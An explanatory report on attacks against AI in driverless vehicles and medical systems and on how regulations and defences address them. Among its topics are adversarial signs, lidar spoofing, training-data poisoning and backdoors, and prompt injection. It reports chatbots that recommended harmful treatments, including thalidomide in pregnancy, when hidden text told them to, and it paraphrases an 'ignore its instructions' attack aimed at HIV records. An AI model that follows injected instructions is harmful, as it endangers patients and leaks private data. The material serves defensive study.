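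The researchers had built the classifier and knew everything about it, so this was a white-box attack. The classifier only had to label signs, whereas a car must first find them in the street scene. The result showed that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier when distance and angle change, which many had doubted, but not that any car on sale would miss the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

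Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University, ran the broadest test on commercial cars. They reported it in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and recreated the three published sign-hiding attacks that had seemed most likely to carry over to unknown systems. They prepared each attack with two publicly available AI models as substitutes for the cars' secret software. Using stop signs and 25 mph signs, they tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three drives for each.

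The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

One explanation is that three of the four cars remembered signs. Once such a car had seen a sign, even for one second, it remembered the sign until it had driven past, even if the researchers hid it for up to a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, it has only a 12 percent chance of hiding the sign throughout (0.9²⁰). Memory makes attacks with fake signs easier, because the car has to recognise the fake only once. If it has a 10 percent chance of doing so at each of the 20 moments, again independently, the fake has an 88 percent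 chance of getting into its memory.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of a car that had it. The test conditions were also gentle, at 5 miles an hour on a sunny rooftop car park. Success meant only that the dashboard failed to show the sign, not that a car drove through a junction without stopping.

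The 6.67 percent figure applies to an attacker who sticks a pattern on a sign and hopes to fool whatever car comes by. It understates the danger from an attacker who can rent a car of the target model, try all the published attacks and keep the one that works. The 100 percent figure is the relevant one for the owner of the vulnerable car. A robotaxi fleet is a more attractive target in this respect than mixed traffic because all its cars run much the same software, though outsiders can't easily rent one to experiment on.

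### False lidar signals

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. An attacker with a laser can mask these reflections, so that the sensor misses a real object, or add false ones, so that it detects an object that isn't there. Until recently, researchers had managed this only indoors or against vehicles moving at walking pace.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested an attack on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). A car with a lidar on its roof drove at up to 60 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of its lane, while roadside equipment tracked the sensor from 110 metres away. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 percent of the time as the car went from 70 to 20 metres away, which took about three seconds.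 Twenty metres is the car's braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time.

They also tested a newer lidar that marks its own pulses to distinguish them from others. Beyond 50 metres, the software always found the pedestrian when there was no attack, but never found the pedestrian during one. The results at closer range are hard to interpret because, between 20 and 40 metres, the software found the pedestrian only about half the time even without an attack.

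In a final test, a small driverless vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, drove into an inflatable car at 5 kilometres an hour. Without the attack, it had stopped seven metres short. This is the strongest evidence that a false signal can cause a collision, but the program relied on lidar to find obstacles. According to a review, *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an attacker can hide an object only if the interference is nearly continuous and still works at close range, and if the vehicle gives lidar more weight than its other sensors. Sato and colleagues' equipment was also expensive and worked only on a straight, flat road. They informed companies that use lidar before publishing, and acknowledge that robotaxi operators may have their own countermeasures.

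The high cost of an attack is a weak protection if somebody finds a cheaper method. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors, with no electronics, to add objects to lidar data or remove them. In a simulation built from measurements with real mirrors, the false data led Autoware into dangerous manoeuvres.

### Poisoned medical data

All the attacks described so far happen while the system is in use. An attacker who poisons training data acts months or years earlier, and may never interact with the finished product.

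Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a data-poisoning attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They replaced a small part of it with false medical articles and compared models trained on the result with models trained on the clean text. Replacing 0.001 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough to make harmful answers more common. In the vaccine test, that meant 2,000 articles, which cost five US dollars to generate and raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8 percent, according to a passage that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*.

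The increase is modest, and headlines about a whole model collapsing exaggerate it. It is more worrying that the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge. A hospital that chose a model by those scores could not tell that it had been poisoned.

The models were small, with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, costing under 100 dollars, to poison a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, TechSpot reports. The estimate assumes that the same share of false text has the same effect at any scale, and that the developer collects the articles and does not filter them out. A supplement to the study separates parts of The Pile that anybody can add to, such as general web pages, from parts with expert or editorial control, such as the PubMed medical database. Most of the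 medical terms were in the PubMed parts, which are harder to poison.

A sepsis alert learns from hospital records, so an attacker would need access to those records or to a firm that processes them. That is harder than putting up a web page, but hospital datasets are far smaller than those collected from the web, so fewer false examples might be enough. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* lists laboratory studies in which attacks on image-recognition networks succeeded 70 to 95 percent of the time with 100 to 500 poisoned pictures, in collections of 10,000 to a million. Most of these pictures were everyday photographs, and some were medical images.

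Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor. The attacker adds a mark to some training pictures and gives them a wrong label. The trained model then behaves normally until an input contains the mark. Ordinary tests do not contain the mark, so even an excellent result is no evidence against a backdoor.

### Stealing models and patient records

An attacker who can query a model can train a copy on its answers. Copying a sepsis alert causes its vendor a commercial loss and can also endanger patients. The copy moves the attacker from black-box access to something closer to white-box access, because they can search it for weaknesses unobserved and then try those weaknesses on the original.

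Other attacks target the privacy of patients whose records were used to train the model. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model's prediction for that record is unusually confident. If the model was trained only on records of people with HIV, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of the training records.

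Hospitals sometimes train a model jointly to avoid sharing records. Each hospital keeps its own data and sends out only corrections to the model, computed from that data. These corrections can reveal the data. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review, describes work in which a single correction from a language model was enough to recover substantial parts of the training text. Joint training therefore means records are stored in fewer places, but it does not by itself guarantee privacy.

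AI agents, which look things up and take actions for a user, create another leak. An agent may open a patient's identity or insurance details when the question needs only a blood test result, and never mention them in its answer. A check of the answers alone would miss this. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tests for it with 22,000 trials for each model.

### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of text. It has no reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should use only as information. Prompt injection exploits this by supplying text that the model treats as an instruction.

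In a direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured hospital AI assistant to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. In an indirect injection, the malicious instruction is in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or a guideline. It can also be in an image, which is why *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* examines models that read cancer images.

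Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures for medical chatbots in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 consultations, such as a pregnant woman asking about nausea, and added hidden text that pushed the model towards a harmful treatment, in some cases by citing invented research. They ran each consultation on three small commercial models, three times with the hidden text and three times without it. The models recommended the harmful treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with the hidden text and in 4 of the 108 without it. In 75 of the conversations with the hidden text, the model still recommended the treatment two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

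In October 2025 the team also tested whether the hidden text could make three of the most capable models then on sale recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None did so without the hidden text. Five attempts per model is very few, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Developers have since released newer models.

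In the test of the three larger models, malicious code in the patient's web browser altered the question on its way to the chatbot. An attacker with that much control could simply alter the answer on the screen. The experiment shows that the models did not resist false instructions, but even a perfectly resistant model would make little difference against this particular attacker.

Indirect injection is a more realistic danger, because the attacker needs only to get a document into a collection that the chatbot searches. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compiles 644 direct attacks and 582 indirect ones, which place a false document among those the model receives, and tests 13 models with attacks from this collection. It grades each answer from 0 to 4 by the harm it could do, counting 2 and above as a successful attack and 3 and above as serious harm. The rates of successful attacks and serious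 harm often diverged. With false documents, a larger share of failures were moderate than with direct attacks.

These results come with two cautions. First, every indirect case starts with the false document already in the model's input, so estimating the risk in a hospital requires multiplying the reported rate by the chance that the search would return that document. If the model follows a false guideline 40 percent of the time but the search returns it for one relevant question in 50, the risk is 0.8 percent per relevant question. Second, another AI model did the grading, and about 27 percent of its grades were unreadable. The researchers counted these as unsafe, which is prudent but inflates the reported rates.

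### Defences that work until somebody defeats them

In **adversarial training**, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer to each altered input. Formally, this method minimises the average of the worst error within distance ε of each example, rather than the average error on the examples themselves. It usually makes the kind of attack used in training much harder, but it takes much more computing and tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat. A detector trained only against faint noise may still fail when a sticker is in view.

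In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) first improved the attack on lidar positioning so that it worked in cities and indoors, where earlier versions often failed. They then defeated it by comparing the vehicle's movement as measured by lidar with the movement measured by its motion sensors, which a laser cannot affect. For example, a leftward drift that appears in the lidar data but not in the motion sensor data indicates a problem.

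Comparison is harder when the sensors are supposed to detect the same object. If a taxi brakes when either its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide one, but can stop the taxi with a false signal to either. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false stops harder to cause, but lets an attacker hide an obstacle by fooling only one sensor. The first rule is safer for pedestrians but causes more needless stops. Sato and colleagues consider combining sensors helpful but far from sufficient, because researchers have attacked cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors too. Attacking two sensors at once is still harder than attacking one, particularly when the false signals have to match.

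**Checking inputs and outputs.** The laser attack that erases objects leaves an unusual scatter of random points, which Sato and colleagues expect software to detect fairly easily. For chatbots, a second model can remove commands from documents before the chatbot reads them. Lee, Jang and Choi tested four defences, including such filters, and found that reducing the number of successful attacks did not always reduce the number of seriously harmful answers. If a vendor reports only that its filter blocks most attacks, the filter may have blocked mainly the mild ones.

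Alber and colleagues checked outputs instead. Their program breaks a model's answer into simple statements, such as that a drug treats a disease, and looks each one up in a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that catch rate with the share of warnings that are correct, was 85.7 percent, which implies that about one warning in five was false. The method works for both poisoning and hidden instructions because the check doesn't depend on why an answer is wrong. It can't catch advice that is true in general but wrong for the patient.

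An attacker who knows about a check can look for inputs that pass it. NIST notes that most defences for machine learning are empirical, meaning they are adopted because they seem to work, and that new attacks may defeat them. A report that a system withstood five known attacks is useful evidence about those attacks, but it does not guarantee that the system will withstand others.

### Randomised smoothing

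Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The most widely used is randomised smoothing, which needs no knowledge of the attack, only a limit on its size. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the model label every copy.
3. Take the most common label as the answer.
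4. From the votes, estimate pA, the probability of the winning label, and pB, the probability of the runner-up. To be safe, use a low estimate for pA and a high one for pB.

No change to the picture smaller than the certified radius R can then alter the answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

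This is because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. In the worst case, a change of size r lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by the same amount. In the example, these values start at 1.28 and −1.28 and both reach 0 at r = 0.64, where the two labels have equal votes. With any smaller change, the original label must still have more votes.

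The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 0.0017 to every number, which is less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. Turning a single black pixel white changes each of its three colour values by 1, which gives a size of √3, or about 1.73, and exceeds the radius. A sticker that covers 1 percent of the picture and changes its values by 0.5 has a size of about 19, roughly thirty times the radius, so the certificate in this example does not cover the well-known stop-sign attacks.

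The guarantee is that a smoothed model's answer will not change, even if that answer is wrong. It applies to changes added to an image's pixel values, and gives no useful assurance if a road sign has been turned or the training data poisoned. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues the general point in its title.

The estimates of pA and pB also carry a small risk of error. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the model labels 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and the risk that the estimate is wrong is 0.1 percent. Even if all 10,000 labels agree, the estimate of pA can be no higher than about 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 1.6 for σ = 0.5. More noise would raise the cap but make the picture harder for the model to recognise. Labelling 10,000 copies of each picture would also require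 100,000 runs of the model every second for a taxi camera that takes ten pictures a second.

### The best certificates so far

Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that smoothing needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise would spread through a simplified version of the network near each picture. It reports nearly ten times the speed of standard smoothing and higher certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures on which the model is both correct and certified.

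*LipNeXt* (2026) instead uses networks that limit how fast their scores can change, and extends this method to models with billions of adjustable numbers. If no score can move by more than 1 for each unit of change in the picture, and the top two scores are 0.8 apart, then no change smaller than 0.4 can swap them. The method needs no random copies or voting, and its certificates carry no statistical risk. *LipNeXt* describes even a 0.1 percent rate of false certificates as unacceptable where security is critical. For a road-sign reader that makes ordinary mistakes more often than that, the small size of the changes a certificate covers is a more serious weakness than the statistical risk.

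These certified changes are still small. A smoothing method that Yang and colleagues published in 2020, which the Laplace-bridged paper uses for comparison, limits the plain sum of all the changes to a picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, it certified 69.8 percent of pictures correctly for a total change of 0.5, and 29.2 percent for a total of 3, which is enough to turn one black pixel white. The newer methods improve on standard smoothing but work with the same kind of limit. They also certify only the label of a single picture, while a taxi has to find each object, follow it from one picture to the next and decide whether to brake.

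## How security requirements are written for vehicles and medical devices

No known defence stops every attack on a taxi's cameras or a hospital's software, so regulators cannot reasonably demand complete security. They ask manufacturers to identify the likely attacks, choose protections in proportion to the risk, and keep evidence that the protections work, all of which an assessor can check.

### A threat analysis for a taxi's remote-assistance link

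Car makers can analyze security risks using ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, point out that the standard specifies the steps of the analysis but not how to carry them out. Each company has to create its own rating scales or borrow existing ones.

A driverless taxi's remote-assistance link shows how the steps work. When the taxi cannot determine how to get past a parked fire engine, it stops and contacts a remote operator in a control centre. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, the operator may not drive the taxi. The operator may change its route, switch the driving system on or off, order the taxi to pull over, or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place at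 up to 6 kilometres an hour.

The analysts list the **assets**, meaning everything of value that an attack could compromise. In this example, the assets include the operator's orders, which nobody else should be able to alter (integrity); the video of the passengers, which should stay private (confidentiality); and the link itself, which has to work when the taxi needs it (availability).

**Damage.** They then ask what would happen if an asset lost one of these properties. A false stop order sent to the whole fleet could halt thousands of taxis at once, some in tunnels or in front of ambulances. The standard rates damage to road users from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, money, operation and privacy. People could die here, so the safety rating is severe. If the taxi's software enforces the ban on remote driving, an attacker who seizes the link cannot steer, which limits the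 damage. The software should also refuse an order to switch off the driving system while the taxi is moving.

**Attack path and feasibility.** An attack path is the series of steps that leads to the damage. One way to rate its feasibility is to add up points for the effort it takes. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give the points from EVITA, a European research project, in which a higher total means a harder attack. An analyst might score three paths to the false stop order like this:

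| Path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge of the system | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dishonest operator sends it | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| An outsider tricks an operator into revealing a password | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| An outsider takes a taxi apart and extracts a key that the whole fleet shares | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 28 |

The third path scores 28 points: 10 for taking up to six months, 6 for needing an expert, 7 for needing internal company information, 1 for needing brief access to a few vehicles and 4 for needing specialised equipment. If up to 13 points counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low and anything above 24 as very low, the first two paths have high feasibility and the third has very low feasibility.

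**Risk.** The company combines the damage with the feasibility of the easiest path to get a value from 1 to 5. It may choose its own formula or table, such as this one:

| Damage | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The false stop order scores 5. The standard's example table also assigns negligible damage the same value no matter how easy the attack is, as the software firm itemis notes.

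**Treatment.** The company can remove the feature that creates the risk, reduce the risk, share it with another party such as an insurer, or accept it. If the company gives every operator a physical login key, a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. That might raise the second path to 21 points, but the risk stays at 5 because a dishonest operator already has a key.

The company could then program its server to pass on stop orders to no more than three taxis at a time. A dishonest operator could now do only moderate damage, and the risk falls to 3. The shared key still puts the whole fleet in danger, with a risk of 2, because an attacker who has it can bypass the server. Giving each taxi its own key would close that path. An attacker might also take over the server and lift the limit, so the analysts have to add that path and score it.

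The scores are less precise than they look, because two competent analysts could disagree by a few points, which is enough to move an attack path from one level to the next. The standard also leaves out the intruder's possible motives, according to the testing company UL Solutions. EVITA starts from motives, which range from terrorism and insurance fraud to clearing the road ahead. Leaving motives out avoids guesswork, but an attack that would profit nobody can then score as high as one that criminals would pay for. An assessor can check that the analysts considered dishonest staff and gave reasons for their scores, but cannot measure whether a score is correct.

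### UN Regulation 155: approving the company and the car

UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment of this kind for type approval. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, and manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet it.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to obtain two approvals. For the first, which applies to the company, an authority examines its cybersecurity management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it finds and handles threats from a vehicle type's development until no vehicles of that type remain in use. The certificate is valid for at most three years.

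The second approval covers each vehicle type. The manufacturer submits its risk assessment, a description of its protections and its test results. The authority checks the documents and then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. For the taxi, testers might record a genuine stop order, send it again an hour later and see whether the taxi stops.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including staff who abuse their access to servers, manipulation of functions for operating a vehicle remotely, and interference with sensors. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has skipped any of them, left out proportionate protections or tested too little. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the reports or the response are inadequate,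 the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, and the manufacturer may then also lose the approvals of its vehicle types.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires "proportionate" protections and "sufficient" testing, but each authority decides what minimum performance that means. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, one lenient authority could weaken the rules for all of them. Authorities therefore have to share their methods before they grant a first approval, and the others have 14 days to comment. Italy's Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, for example, set out separate procedures for the certificate and the vehicle type in its document *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022).

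Suppliers cannot obtain this approval. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that the vehicle manufacturer must identify the risks its suppliers bring and pass security requirements on to them. The firm that makes the taxi's modem is therefore bound mainly by its contract with the taxi's maker.

### Section 524B and the FDA's guidance

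Section 524B of US device law has set cybersecurity requirements since March 2023. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, as the section is titled in the U.S. Code, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly. An infusion pump with a USB port meets that criterion even if its maker never meant it to go online, and so does a sepsis alert on a hospital server.

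A company that applies to sell such a device has three main duties:

- It must have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, an agreed way for outside researchers to report a flaw and for the company to warn users.
- It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide patches. Known unacceptable flaws can wait for a regular update cycle, but the company must patch critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.
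- It must give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including those from other companies and open-source projects.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) describes the evidence that should accompany an application. The guidance does not bind companies, but the FDA can reject a device that lacks adequate protection. One example in the guidance is alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the maker could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the product already on sale.

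The FDA recommends that vendors assume in their threat models that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, delete or resend messages. The vendor of a sepsis alert therefore cannot rely on the hospital's firewall and has to verify that each laboratory result came from the laboratory. Vendors should also consider attacks that harm many patients at once. For example, if an attack restarted all the bedside monitors on a network together, a ward might not have enough staff to watch every patient.

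Safety engineers usually estimate how often a fault will occur. The FDA considers this impossible for attacks, because past incidents do not predict future ones, so it asks how easily someone could exploit a flaw. A fault that freezes the sepsis alert for a minute twice a year might pass a safety assessment, but an attacker who knows the trigger can cause it repeatedly.

The software list should give each component's known flaws, its level of support and the date support ends. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, a hospital can search its lists for devices that contain that component. The FDA also asks companies to track what share of known flaws they have patched, how long each patch took and how long it took to reach devices in use.

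### Genuine data that fools the model

These rules work well against stolen passwords, forged messages and altered software. But a sticker on a stop sign can cause a driverless taxi to misidentify the sign without anyone breaking into the system. The camera works, the software is the approved version, and the image shows the sign accurately. Similarly, a hospital scan can have a valid digital signature and still contain a pattern that causes the model to make an error.

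The FDA notes that cryptographic checks confirm data integrity but "do not verify data validity", and it recommends checking that values fall within safe limits. Such a check would catch a body temperature of 73 °C, but not an altered scan in which every pixel has a plausible brightness.

The FDA applies its security objectives to devices that contain AI and expects threat models to cover supply chain risks, so a reviewer could ask about poisoned training data. However, it lists algorithm changes as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same, and asks for less documentation in that case. Retraining a sepsis model on new records appears to fit that description, even though this is the step where poisoned records would enter.

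UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A laser aimed at a vehicle's lidar plausibly counts as such a threat, since the annex mentions interference with sensors. A sticker on a road sign fits the definition less clearly because it doesn't touch the vehicle. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant threats, so an authority can ask about stickers, but a manufacturer could reply that the rules on driving performance cover sign reading.

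Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The vendor of a sepsis alert, for example, might have to show who can add records to the training data, how it would detect false ones, and how it would rebuild the model without them.

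The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to turn this wording into a procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* says the draft has been in formal consultation since May 2026 and is due for publication in January 2027. Under the draft, a provider identifies the weaknesses and threats specific to its AI, rates the risks, and chooses measures for each kind of attack. It then tests those measures, stating what it assumes the attacker knows. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has a clause on generative AI. Other standards cover conventional cybersecurity, so a provider needs to follow those too.

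CEN-CENELEC says the draft gives objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, but does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits faint noise better than a large sticker or a laser that hides a pedestrian from the vehicle. Its broader term, "model evasion", covers any attack that changes the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. An assessor who accepted tests against faint noise alone would miss the attacks most practical on the street.

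| Document | Stolen passwords and forged messages | Poisoned training data | Real signs or scans that fool the model | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Covered | Only as an "other relevant" threat | Sensor interference listed, altered signs not | Vehicle makers, now |
| Section 524B and FDA guidance | Covered | Only as a supply-chain risk | Checks on format and range | Device makers, now (the guidance is advice) |
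| AI Act, Article 15 | Covered in general terms | Named | Named | Sepsis alert vendors from August 2028 |
| prEN 18282 | Left to other standards | Measures and tests | Measures and tests | Nobody: a voluntary draft |

The gap is widest for the taxi, because Article 15 does not bind its maker directly. The maker can use prEN 18282 voluntarily, or enter its sign-reading model as an asset in an ISO/SAE 21434 analysis. But the feasibility points fit this kind of attack poorly, because they measure the attacker's effort, not how often the attack succeeds. Success rates varied sharply in the University of California tests of four commercial cars.

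### Products that stay in use for decades

A device's security can weaken even if nobody changes the device. The FDA expects flaws to become easier to exploit over a product's life, as attackers share methods and tools improve. AI can speed this up by supplying skills that attackers lack and shortening their work.

Feasibility ratings depend on the skill and time an attack takes, so they can go out of date quickly. If AI tools let a beginner extract the taxi fleet's shared key in a week, where an expert once needed six months, the points for time would fall from 10 to 1 and those for expertise from 6 to 0. The total would fall from 28 to 13, raising feasibility from very low to high and the risk from 2 to 5. A manufacturer that accepted the original risk at the design stage would then have to act on taxis already in service.

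A cryptographic algorithm can also become insecure suddenly if somebody finds a mathematical weakness in it. UN Regulation 155 lists the use of algorithms that will soon be obsolete as a threat, and the FDA advises device makers to leave spare storage and processing power for future security updates. A taxi or pump whose encryption is fixed in its hardware may have to leave service early if that encryption is broken.

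Someone also has to remain responsible for security after support or production ends. The FDA wants companies to tell users when support will end and to transfer the remaining risk only to users who can manage it. A hospital with a security team might isolate an old pump on a separate network, but a patient at home could not. In Europe, the duties under UN Regulation 155 continue after production ends, but it is less clear how they are enforced. A document recorded by GlobalAutoRegs contains a request for the UN's working party to give guidance on the legal basis of such duties and on which authority they concern.

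### When a lock delays a doctor

The FDA recommends that medical devices refuse any action that is not expressly permitted. This would keep out attackers, but it could also lock out a doctor in an emergency. Suppose an emergency team finds a patient barely breathing while an infusion pump delivers too much sedative. If the pump accepts commands only from staff of another ward and nobody on the team has a password, they cannot use its controls to lower the dose. The FDA also expects manufacturers to make sure that security measures do not create new safety risks and that safety measures do not create new security risks.

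A hospital cannot compare the risk from login delays with the risk from attacks numerically. If staff need urgent access to pumps 500 times a year and the login causes a dangerous delay in 1 percent of cases, five patients a year are at risk. There is no comparable figure for attacks, since the FDA holds that nobody can calculate their likelihood from past incidents. A better solution is a design that gives doctors urgent access without opening the pump to the network.

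For sensitive commands, the FDA suggests requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, that a distant attacker cannot perform. A physical control can also provide emergency access. For example, a button on an infusion pump could stop the infusion without a login, while changes to the software or the permitted dose would still need one. The button would add little risk, because a malicious visitor could already stop the infusion by pulling out the tube. Similarly, a doctor can suspend the shocks from many implanted defibrillators by holding a magnet over the patient's chest.

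Stopping an infusion is not always safe, because some patients depend on a drug to maintain their blood pressure. For those drugs, emergency access might also have to allow dose changes within preset limits. The manufacturer could then write a requirement that an assessor can test: any clinician at the bedside can stop or adjust the infusion within ten seconds without a password, no network message can do so without a login, and the pump sounds an alarm and records each use of emergency access. Testers can time nurses who have never used that pump, and security specialists can try to trigger emergency access from outside the room.

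The pump also needs a rule for what to do when it detects an attack. The FDA advises weighing benefit and risk before letting a security event change how a device works. If the pump shut down whenever it detected suspicious traffic, an attacker could stop a patient's treatment by sending some. It would usually be safer for the pump to disconnect from the network, warn the nurse and continue the infusion at the last confirmed dose.

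## Fail-safe design: what a system does when it cannot go on

Some systems are designed to keep going when something goes wrong, such as an infusion pump that continues at its last confirmed dose, and others to stop, such as a taxi that pulls over. The right design depends on whether the system has a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain without unreasonable risk, and on how quickly it can reach that state.

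### Safe states and the time needed to reach them

A fail-safe system enters a safe state when something fails, usually by stopping. A lift, for example, clamps its brakes when the power goes off. A fail-operational system keeps performing the essential task after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. An airliner that loses an engine over the ocean, for instance, has to keep flying. A system in a degraded mode does a reduced version of its task, such as running at a lower speed or with a simpler rule.

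A driverless taxi on a motorway needs all three. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop from 100 kilometres an hour in about seven seconds and 96 metres, but it would then be standing in a traffic lane with lorries coming up behind it. If the nearest safe place is an exit two kilometres ahead and the taxi slows to 60 kilometres an hour to reach it, it has to see, steer and brake for two more minutes, so it needs a backup for whatever has failed.

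The backup only has to last for those two minutes. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the chance that it fails on the way to the exit is about 1 in 300,000. Over a ten-hour shift the chance would be about 1 in 1,000, which is a good reason not to let the taxi keep collecting passengers on its backup.

An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. If the sensor fails, the pump alerts the patient and returns to a background dose that the patient and doctor chose beforehand. Some pumps do this after about 20 minutes without a reading. Stopping would be unsafe because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. Keeping the latest adjusted dose would also be unsafe, since it may have been high to deal with a meal. The preset dose controls blood sugar less well, but people used pumps this way for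 decades before automatic adjustment existed.

The safe state for a sepsis alert is for staff to look for sepsis without it, which they will do only if they know it has stopped. A broken alert is silent, but so is a working one when nobody on the ward is ill. Suppose a ward normally gets four alerts a day, at random times. An eight-hour shift without any would happen about 26 percent of the time (e^(−4/3)), so staff would not suspect a fault after a quiet shift. Even a whole day of silence would happen by chance about once in 55 days. If the program calculates scores every 15 minutes, it could show the time of the latest score and sound a warning after two missed calculations, so that the ward would find out about a failure within half an hour.

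| System | Safe state | How long the system must keep working first | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on a motorway | Stopped, away from traffic | Seconds to minutes | Fail-operational, then a stop |
| Insulin pump without its sensor | Preset dose, for a limited time | It must not stop at all | Degraded mode with an alarm |
| Sepsis alert | Staff know it is off and check patients themselves | Not at all, if the warning works | Fail-safe, with a warning |

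### Self-diagnosis

A fail-safe response can start only after the system, or somebody near it, notices the failure. The European Commission's 2022 Regulation requires a driverless car to diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a fault does not significantly affect its driving, the car must respond safely but may continue. If it can no longer drive properly, it must stop, allowing for any damage to its brakes or steering. It must also tell its passengers and any remote operator about a major failure immediately.

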